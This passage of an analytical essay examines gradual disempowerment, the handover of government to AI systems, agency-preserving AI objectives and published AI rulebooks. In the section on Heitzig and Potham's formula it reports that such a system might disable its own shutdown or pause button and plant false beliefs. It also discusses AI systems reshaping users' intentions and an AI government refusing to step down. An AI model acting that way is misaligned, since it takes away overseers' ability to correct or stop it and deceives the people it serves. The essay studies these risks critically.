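Each loss makes the others harder to repair. If people without wages live on state payments, they become more dependent on the state while it becomes less dependent on them. If they ask the state to protect their culture from AI, they give it more power over what they think. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while some kinds of work still required people, much of the safeguard would remain.

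Duvenaud first expects a long comfortable period in which prices fall, services improve, and people enjoy what he calls their luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes when land or energy runs short, because a family living on an acre might then look "criminally decadent" when the same resources could support millions of digital minds. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Earth is a tiny part of the universe, so AI systems could easily leave it to humans. Duvenaud replied that somebody would have to be able to make that promise on everyone's behalf. In the same way, monkeys beside a growing city are safe as long as its government protects their forest, rather than leaving each neighbour free to build a little further into it.

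Adelstein would leave humans the solar system, but his argument that digital minds outnumber and therefore outweigh people could also be used one day to justify taking the solar system from them.

### Who would own the machines

Davidson finds the economic part of this story unconvincing. People will stop earning wages, but some people will still own the companies, chips and land, and AI systems can invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn something, governments can tax it at more than 50%. He expects this to concentrate wealth in a few hands rather than disempower every human.

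In reply to Davidson's post, Jan Kulveit said that people would struggle to invest in the whole of such a fast-changing economy, and that property and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them. Income can also belong to people in name only. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Davidson asked why property would depend on the state any more than it does today. One possible answer, from Duvenaud's interview, is that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, but they couldn't recover if their work were worthless.

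In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gave another example of how people get left out. Most of the big AI companies were private at the time, so ordinary people who believed in AI could not invest in them directly. They can invest once a company sells shares to the public, but by then they have missed its earlier growth.

Davidson suggests a way to make people less dependent on yearly payments. The state would tax AI once to give everyone a lump sum, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. This would be more secure than a yearly payment that politicians could cut, but it would still fail if the state stopped enforcing the property rights of people it didn't need.

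Davidson and Kulveit disagree about culture for similar reasons. Davidson thinks that people with money will decide what AI systems produce, and that those who choose well will flourish and others will copy them. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want to buy. For example, he says that anonymous accounts run by people with very little money influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson points out that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. That protects people only if the owners want what is good for them and not just their attention, and the owners of social media companies have not always wanted that.

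### What "aligned" means

Much of the argument depends on what "aligned" means. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in power. Kulveit agrees if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want on reflection, but not if it means doing what the developer wants and handling conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Davidson disagrees even about the weaker meaning, because he considers gradual disempowerment by such systems a much smaller danger than AI systems that seek power.

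Government is the clearest example of Kulveit's case. If a state's AI systems serve the state as an institution, its leaders may end up approving decisions they no longer influence. If the systems serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asks why leaders with honest AI advisers wouldn't foresee their loss of influence and change the systems' goals. Duvenaud replies that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI systems that were good at organising opposition to the government.

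Davidson guesses that a scenario where every human loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough, and he found the scenario more convincing than he had expected after trying to build the strongest argument for it. In that argument, people prefer AI systems that flatter them, companies stop selling honest ones, and nobody hears the warning.

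Even if Davidson's estimate is right, it gives most citizens little reassurance. If fifty owners keep all the power in a country, humans still control it, but nearly everyone who lives there has lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a score from 0 to 1 for human influence, and acknowledge that it doesn't specify how that influence is distributed.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

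Several of these disputes are about facts, and both sides have said something about what would change their minds. Davidson wants concrete examples of strong incentives to harm people, such as a reason to stop producing food, and some estimate of whether those incentives would outweigh human wealth, laws and honest advice. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much of the economy AI systems control, how many major corporate decisions they make, and whether votes still affect what governments do. The table applies these ideas, along with Adelstein's conditions, to the main factual questions.

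| Question | Evidence for handing over | Evidence for keeping control |
|---|---|---|
| Can people tell whether an AI system is trustworthy? | Systems that pass tests go on to behave well in lower-stakes work for years | Systems pass the tests and later misbehave |
| Will people who aren't needed keep their wealth? | Their access to land and energy holds up when these run short | Their access shrinks although they still own shares |
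| Does competition override what people want? | Rival firms and countries make agreements and keep them | They keep delegating after seeing clear harm |

Better data wouldn't settle the moral disputes. Adelstein thinks that if there are moral truths, AI systems should follow them even where they are strange and unwelcome. Duvenaud thinks moral facts depend on what is in people's heads, so an outcome that no human would endorse can't be a success. He also rejects the argument that people should let values change because past changes were improvements. Every earlier society looks worse to us partly because we judge it by our own values, and a future society with different values would see itself as an improvement on ours for the same reason.

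Duvenaud and Adelstein are closer on the practical question than this suggests. Duvenaud says that a good outcome probably does look "mostly handed off", provided that people would approve of how the AI systems had run things if the systems asked them. Adelstein wants a long period of testing and, if the handover comes early, a way to reverse it. Neither defends a permanent handover to untested systems. They still disagree about what should happen if the AI systems and the people they asked reached different conclusions.

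### Both arguments in year 40

Adelstein's argument supports the example country's handover less than its voters might think. Most of the value he hopes to gain lies in distant space and in the lives of digital minds, while the voters handed over their own budgets, courts and defence. His compromise would leave nearby matters like these with humans. His points about virtue and competence still apply, and fairer courts would be a real gain, but these reasons would have to justify the handover on their own.

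Forty years of comfort don't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because Duvenaud's prediction includes a long comfortable period, but they don't confirm the prediction either. To judge it, we would need to know whether the government still needs its citizens. It no longer needs them as soldiers or judges. If they still do work that AI can't do and pay most of the taxes, they have some leverage left. If they live on public payments, their comfort depends on the AI systems keeping it as a goal, or on a law that those same systems enforce.

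A shortage would be more informative than another satisfaction survey. For example, a drought in year 35 might leave too little water for both the farms and the data centres. If the AI systems cut their own supply and kept the farms going, that would be evidence that they look after people even when they have to give something up. If they moved the farmers into pleasant flats and kept the water, citizens might still report a satisfaction score of 8.2, but Duvenaud's prediction would have begun to come true.

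This uncertainty gives even someone who cares only about welfare a reason to want people to keep a working right to take control back. Suppose that satisfaction would stay at 7.0 for the next hundred years under human government, and at 8.2 under AI government until something goes wrong, when it would fall to 3. If people can never take control back, AI government is better on average only if the chance of failure is below roughly 0.5% a year. If they can take control back after five bad years and return to 7.0, AI government is better on average as long as that chance is below nearly 6% a year, about ten times as high.

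Adelstein could fairly object that human governments collapse too, which would raise both limits. But nobody knows whether the risk under AI government is 0.1% or 5% a year, and between about 0.5% and 6%, the handover was a good bet only if people kept the right to reverse it. Davidson would put off most work on gradual disempowerment, because people will understand the problem better once it starts and will have AI systems to help them respond. That is sensible advice for a country that can still change course, but the example country gave up its legal means of doing so in year 20, with only half the evidence it has in year 40.

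## How an AI system should respond to a wish to hand over control

The country's AI systems could have objected before the right of reversal lapsed, or at least asked citizens whether they wanted to keep it. Whether they would depends on how their developers build them. Some researchers want AI systems to have an explicit goal of protecting human agency. AI companies have published rules on the subject, and one benchmark measures how well assistants follow similar principles. Nobody designed these for a referendum on self-government, but they suggest what a good response would include.

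### Making agency a separate goal

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI system that does what people want would reduce their agency, even though most people want to keep some control over their lives. People's intentions come from their upbringing, their surroundings and, increasingly, the advice AI systems give them. A system rewarded for fulfilling intentions can therefore succeed by changing them, as Ruth's assistant did, and Mitelut and colleagues expect this to become easier than fulfilling the intentions people already have. This can happen even if the system doesn't seek power, because each recommendation takes a few options out of consideration, until the person seldom considers anything the system hasn't recommended.

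Mitelut and colleagues simulated people taking advice from a simple learning system that was truthful and never coerced anyone. Small random biases in the advice could still grow. When the system could affect people's values, it changed their goals drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. People might not notice such a change, because they can feel in control of actions that something else caused. The researchers therefore want developers to penalise loss of agency separately, however satisfied the person is, and suggest fixed limits on how far a system may influence anyone's values.

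Mitelut and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for intent-aligned systems in general. A system that served only the intentions people had before they used it would gain nothing by changing them. The argument is stronger against systems that developers train on people's current approval. Because people are poor judges of their own loss of agency, Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems must increasingly do the judging, but that remedy would hand over one more decision. They also allow that AI systems that chose people's goals for them might be safer than systems that pursued people's own goals.

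### A formula for human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, work out in detail what an objective of this kind could be. Their AI system doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. It tries to increase what people could achieve, whatever they turn out to want:

X_h(s) = Σ_g V_h(s, g)^ζ

W_h(s) = log₂ X_h(s)

U_r(s) = −(Σ_h X_h(s)^−ξ)^η

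V_r = E[U_r(s₀) + γU_r(s₁) + γ²U_r(s₂) + …]

The symbols mean the following:

- h is a person, r is the AI system, s is the present situation, and g is a goal that h might have. The situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on follow one another in time.
- V_h(s, g) is the chance that h would reach g if she tried, with later success counting for slightly less. It allows for her limited knowledge, her mistakes and what others are likely to do.
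- ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes a reliable option count for more than several uncertain ones.
- X_h(s) adds up these chances over all the goals h might have. If she can reach exactly eight goals for certain, it is 8.
- W_h(s) is the same quantity in bits, so eight certain goals give her 3 bits of power.
- U_r(s) is the system's score for everyone's power at one moment. It is always negative, and closer to zero is better.
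- ξ (xi) sets how much the system favours people who have little power.
- η (eta) is greater than 1, which discourages the system from leaving people powerless at one time to give them more power at another.
- V_r is the total the system tries to raise. E means the average over possible futures, and γ (gamma), slightly below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before.

The maximising is "soft", meaning the system favours higher-scoring actions but does not always choose the best one. This limits the damage if the formula leaves out something important about power.

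Suppose Ruth has eight possible aims and a 50% chance of achieving whichever she picks. With ζ at 2, X is 8 × 0.5² = 2, or 1 bit. An assistant that raises her chance to 90% for any aim she picks brings X to 8 × 0.9² = 6.48, or about 2.7 bits. An assistant that picks one aim for her and always achieves it lowers X to 1, or 0 bits. The objective therefore rewards AI systems for helping people carry out their choices and penalises them for making the choices for them, even if people are happy either way.

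How the score treats inequality depends on ξ, which Heitzig and Potham set to 1. Leaving η aside, each person then contributes −1/X to the score. If Ruth and Marco have two options each, the total is −1. If Marco loses one option, his contribution alone becomes −1, so no gain in Ruth's options can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham relate this to the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights.

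But in a large population, the protection is much weaker. Cutting Marco from two options to one subtracts 0.5, and raising someone else from two to four adds 0.25, so gains to three other people would outweigh his loss. If everyone in the example country started with two options, the formula would rate it an improvement to leave the two million opponents with one each and give the eight million supporters four. The opponents' losses would total 1 million and the supporters' gains 2 million.

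### What the formula implies for people who want less power

The formula doesn't include Ruth's actual wishes, so wanting less power doesn't make her power count for less. But handing over a decision is also something she can do, so the system wouldn't simply refuse. Heitzig and Potham show that it asks for confirmation before an irreversible action, partly because people make mistakes and partly because waiting keeps the choice open. It eventually obeys, since otherwise she would never really have had the option. In one minimal model where people err 10% of the time, it asks for confirmation twice.

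A revocable handover could increase people's power, because they would get more done and could still take decisions back. A permanent handover is more like the case of self-harm, where the system gives someone the means to harm herself only if it considers her sufficiently rational and expects that she most probably won't use them. By the same reasoning, it would let citizens give up their power permanently only if it expected them not to.

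The analysis of off switches is more worrying. If the system has one button that pauses it and another that destroys it, it generally disables the second, because people would permanently lose its help. If it estimates that its help is very valuable, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped everyone achieve more. Heitzig and Potham report these behaviors but aren't sure they are undesirable, since the system adopts them only when doing so raises total human power. But an AI government built this way could refuse to step down on the grounds that citizens would have less power without it.

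One proposed adjustment that would help is to make the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or against human power. It would then have a reason to keep people able to manage without it. So far the formula has had only a small practical test, in a simulated grid where a locked door separated one person from her goal. In all five training runs, the AI system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way, without any information about where she wanted to go. The test did not show how the system would act in a country with millions of people whose goals conflict.

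### Rules that AI companies have published

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 lists human agency as one of five central values, along with faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

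Much of the guidance concerns everyday help. If a user asks for something that conflicts with a skill she has said she wants to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off, without lecturing her, and let her choose whether it does the task for her or works on it with her. In the fullest example, from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now wants to order a lava cake. Ordering it immediately would break the rules because it ignores her earlier request, but so would a flat refusal. The model should ask whether she means this as an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

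Ulysses' sailors had clear orders to ignore him, but most people are less precise about when an earlier wish should override a later one, so it makes sense for an AI system to ask. The AI systems in year 19 would also have done well to ask, because an old instruction was about to bind people who might no longer agree with it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants "or what future society should choose". The model should point out facts and consequences that people may have overlooked, and shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made. Mitelut and colleagues worry that AI systems will predict people's choices well enough to pre-empt them. Under OpenAI's rule, a system that was 95% sure citizens would renew its mandate would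 still have to ask them.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI also warns models against treating something a user asked for once, in a particular context, as a lasting preference unless she says it is.

The rules on correction are stricter. 日本時事新聞 reports that models must cooperate when authorised people want to monitor, correct, replace or stop them, and that users and developers can't override this. A GPT model that followed the rule couldn't disable its own pause button for people's benefit, whereas Heitzig and Potham's system might. But the rule applies only if somebody has the authority to stop the model. In the example country, citizens lost their legal authority to remove the AI systems in year 20, so a model could stay in charge without breaking any rule.

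OpenAI describes its new guidance on agency as a set of defaults, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most defaults. The company admits that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes. A permanent handover that most voters want is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

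Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and generally to favour their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only themselves. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it, but it should respond differently if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while caring whether that person also has people to turn to.

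In the constitution, Anthropic also says it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows, but it treats irrevocable, high-stakes power over society as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and wants to avoid granting it now where possible. This bears directly on the clause that took effect in year 20. The test of reflection is less help with that clause, because Ruth and Tomas would probably endorse different things on reflection, and Claude would have to guess what people not yet born would endorse.

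### Testing whether assistants support agency

*HumanAgencyBench* tests six kinds of behaviour. AI models write realistic requests from imaginary users, and another AI model grades the assistant's replies. The last column of the table applies each test to a user who wants help with money.

| Behaviour | What a good assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Finds out what it needs to know before answering | Asks when she will need her savings |
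| Avoiding value manipulation | Helps without trying to change what the user cares about | Doesn't press her to value wealth over free time |
| Correcting misinformation | Points out false beliefs in the request | Tells her that an investment she calls safe can lose money |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaves major choices to the user | Doesn't decide for her whether to sell her home |
| Encouraging learning | Teaches a user who wants to learn | Explains how to draw up a budget if she asks to learn |
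| Maintaining social boundaries | Doesn't pose as a friend, partner or professional | Doesn't act as if it were her accountant |

The assistants tested in 2025 gave low to moderate support for agency, which varied a lot between developers and behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an average score can hide a serious weakness. More capable models weren't consistently better. Developers can't rely on ordinary approval training to fix this, because *Who's in Charge?* found that even a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred answers with more potential to disempower the user.

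High scores on these tests wouldn't show that an assistant could handle a handover well. An assistant that refused to make any important decision could score well on deferring such decisions and still frustrate someone with good reasons to delegate. The tests also concern individual users, so they measure support for personal agency and provide little evidence about collective control. Researchers could test support for collective control by asking an assistant to help draft a referendum and checking whether it suggested a trial period, pointed out an expiry clause, or mentioned people who had no vote.

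### Five steps for handling a request

These proposals can be combined into a procedure for an AI system that people ask to take over a decision:

1. Find out whose control is at stake, including people who haven't been asked.
2. Check that they know what they are giving up, and whether the system itself influenced the request.
3. Offer a smaller or temporary delegation.
4. Keep reversal usable for as long as the delegation lasts.
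5. Ask again later, at a time fixed in advance.

Suppose Nadia is tired of managing her household's money and tells her AI assistant to pay the bills, choose the insurance, invest the savings and stop bothering her. The bills come out of her own account, but she and her husband, Karim, own the savings equally. OpenAI's rules require explicit permission for side effects that harm other people more than social norms allow, 日本時事新聞 reports. The assistant can take over Nadia's bills immediately, but she can't give that permission for Karim, so it should ask him about the savings.

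It should then tell her about fees and the chance that investments will fall in value. It should also tell her if its developer earns a commission on the insurance, or if it spent the past month telling her how stressful money is. Her reason also matters, because someone who has hated paperwork for years is making a different request from someone who is upset about missing one payment yesterday.

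The assistant could start by offering to pay routine bills for six months, up to $500 each. KIberblick describes a similar example from the Model Spec, in which an AI agent pays bills automatically but asks first if a payee's bank details have changed. Nadia would keep her passwords, a current list of accounts and a one-page monthly summary that Karim could also follow. After six months, the assistant would ask whether to continue. If she didn't answer, it should keep paying the electricity bill, since stopping would hurt her, but take on nothing new.

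She might reject all this and insist that the assistant handle everything for her indefinitely. It should warn her once, clearly, and then do it, because it is her money and she can change her mind next week.

The same steps apply to the country's vote, on a larger scale. The people affected include the two million opponents, the children and everyone not yet born. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) asks whose agency advisers have in mind. An AI system might protect the agency of the people who voted yes in year 0 by carrying out their decision, but it might have to refuse part of that decision to protect Ines's.

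The AI systems should make sure that voters have heard about the expiry clause, and publish how much political advice they gave during the campaign. They shouldn't be the only judges of whether that advice was fair. They should also ask for options that the ballot left out, such as a ten-year mandate, AI courts with appeals to human judges, or a treaty with the rival country on military command.

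If the handover went ahead, the AI systems would need to support the skills, institutions and independent information described earlier so that people could still reverse it in practice. The systems should ask people whether to renew the handover in year 10, when those who were eight or older at the original vote could take part, and again before year 20.

Citizens might vote for the original terms anyway. The systems could then agree to govern but decline to enforce the expiry clause, and say so before taking office so that voters could look for someone else. This would respect most of what the majority asked for. But it would be only a promise, and in year 40 citizens would be safer if a law and a working institution backed it.

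### What permanence is worth

Making a handover permanent has some benefits. The country saves the cost of keeping human institutions ready, and people can't take power back in a panic. Suppose these benefits add 0.2 units of value if the handover was right, but that permanence costs an extra 10 units if it was wrong, because people can't leave. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio between the two numbers matters. If p is the chance that the handover was a mistake, permanence pays only if

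0.2(1 − p) > 10p

This gives p < 0.2/10.2, or about 2%. The voters would have to be 98% sure that AI government was right for them and for everyone who came after them.

| Assumptions | Permanence pays if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|
| It adds 0.2 if right and costs 10 if wrong | 2.0% |
| It adds 1 if right and costs 10 if wrong | 9.1% |
| It adds 0.2 if right and costs 100 if wrong | 0.2% |
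| It adds 0.2 and costs 10, but a right of reversal would succeed only half the time | 3.8% |

The last row shows that permanence looks like a smaller loss when the right of reversal is weak. If an attempt at reversal had only a one in ten chance of success, the threshold would rise to about 17%. This is a reason to strengthen the right before deciding whether to abolish it.

People can also postpone the choice. Suppose the country keeps the right for twenty years and then gives it up, gaining only half the benefit of immediate permanence, 0.1 instead of 0.2. If the handover was a mistake, there is a 90% chance that people find out and reverse it in that time. Waiting is then worth 0.1(1 − p) − (0.1 × 10)p, or 0.1 − 1.1p, compared with 0.2 − 10.2p for immediate permanence, so waiting is better whenever p is above about 1.1%. Voters who were 98.5% sure the handover was not a mistake would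 gain on average from making it permanent at once, but they would gain more by waiting.

Waiting helps only if people use the time to look for mistakes and then decide again. In the example, the right lasted twenty years, but the clause then ended it automatically, whatever people had learned.

A supporter of permanence could dispute the 0.2. If human governments are likely to misuse a right of reversal, for example by starting a war to get power back, the benefit of permanence is much greater than that. This is a fair point, and nobody knows the true numbers. But the AI systems shouldn't make the estimate, because they would keep power if it favoured permanence.

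### When protecting people becomes paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. An AI system that questions every wish to give something up could easily become paternalistic and irritating. Adults sometimes sensibly defer to others. If Marco understands his arrangement and can end it, his assistant should not make him choose his own dinner to improve his character.

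A warning interferes very little, because it leaves the choice with him and may tell him something he didn't know. Repeating it every evening would wear him down. After the first warning, the assistant needs a new reason to raise the subject, such as a change in his circumstances or a review date he agreed to.

Delay needs more justification. An assistant can hold a payment for a few minutes if the bank details look wrong, much as Mill's passer-by can stop someone at the unsafe bridge. A longer pause makes sense if Nadia wants to put her life savings into something she can't sell. Either delay should last only as long as it takes to check what she knows and wants. If the assistant keeps asking for confirmation and never acts, it has refused her without admitting it, so Heitzig and Potham's point about obedience applies.

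An assistant that refuses should say so openly and explain which part it won't do. The clearest reason to refuse is to protect people other than the one asking, which has little to do with paternalism. An assistant that declines to invest Karim's savings without asking him is protecting Karim, not saving Nadia from herself. Similarly, AI systems that won't enforce the expiry clause are mainly protecting Tomas, who voted no, and Ines, who had no vote. Ruth's right to give up her own say for as long as she likes doesn't extend to theirs.

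The argument is harder to make if nobody else is affected. For example, a thousand adults without children might settle on an island and unanimously ask an AI system to govern them for life, with no way to reverse the decision. Mill would object and Nozick would allow it, as they did with voluntary slavery contracts. The system could offer to govern for ten years at a time, renewing the mandate automatically unless someone objected. If the islanders never changed their minds, they would lose almost nothing. The system would still be overriding their stated wish, and would need to admit that.

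An AI system can also exercise power by refusing it. Eight million people voted for the handover, so a system that rejected part of the terms would be vetoing a democratic decision. If human courts were convicting innocent people, refusing the whole job could do serious harm. So the system should usually accept a temporary mandate and refuse only to make it permanent. After a refusal, voters can pass the permanence clause again with better evidence, but they can't undo a permanent handover by voting.

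Another objection is that if the few companies that make capable AI systems all forbid permanent handovers, they have decided what constitutions other countries may adopt. Publishing the rules is a start. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how AI treats them so that they can question it. But questioning a rule gives people much less say than voting on it, and legislatures would be better placed to set this limit. The European Commission's science and ethics advisers moved in that direction in November 2026, when they called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for AI deployments that are hard to reverse, as DG Humana reports.

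An AI system should comply most readily when people ask for control back. It may warn them that human courts will be slower or that the new ministers lack experience, and it may take the time needed to transfer the work safely. It shouldn't refuse because it thinks they are wrong. Citizens who reasonably worry that a panic or a demagogue could prompt such a request can guard against this themselves, for instance by requiring two votes six months apart. The AI system would then only be applying a delay that they had chosen in advance.
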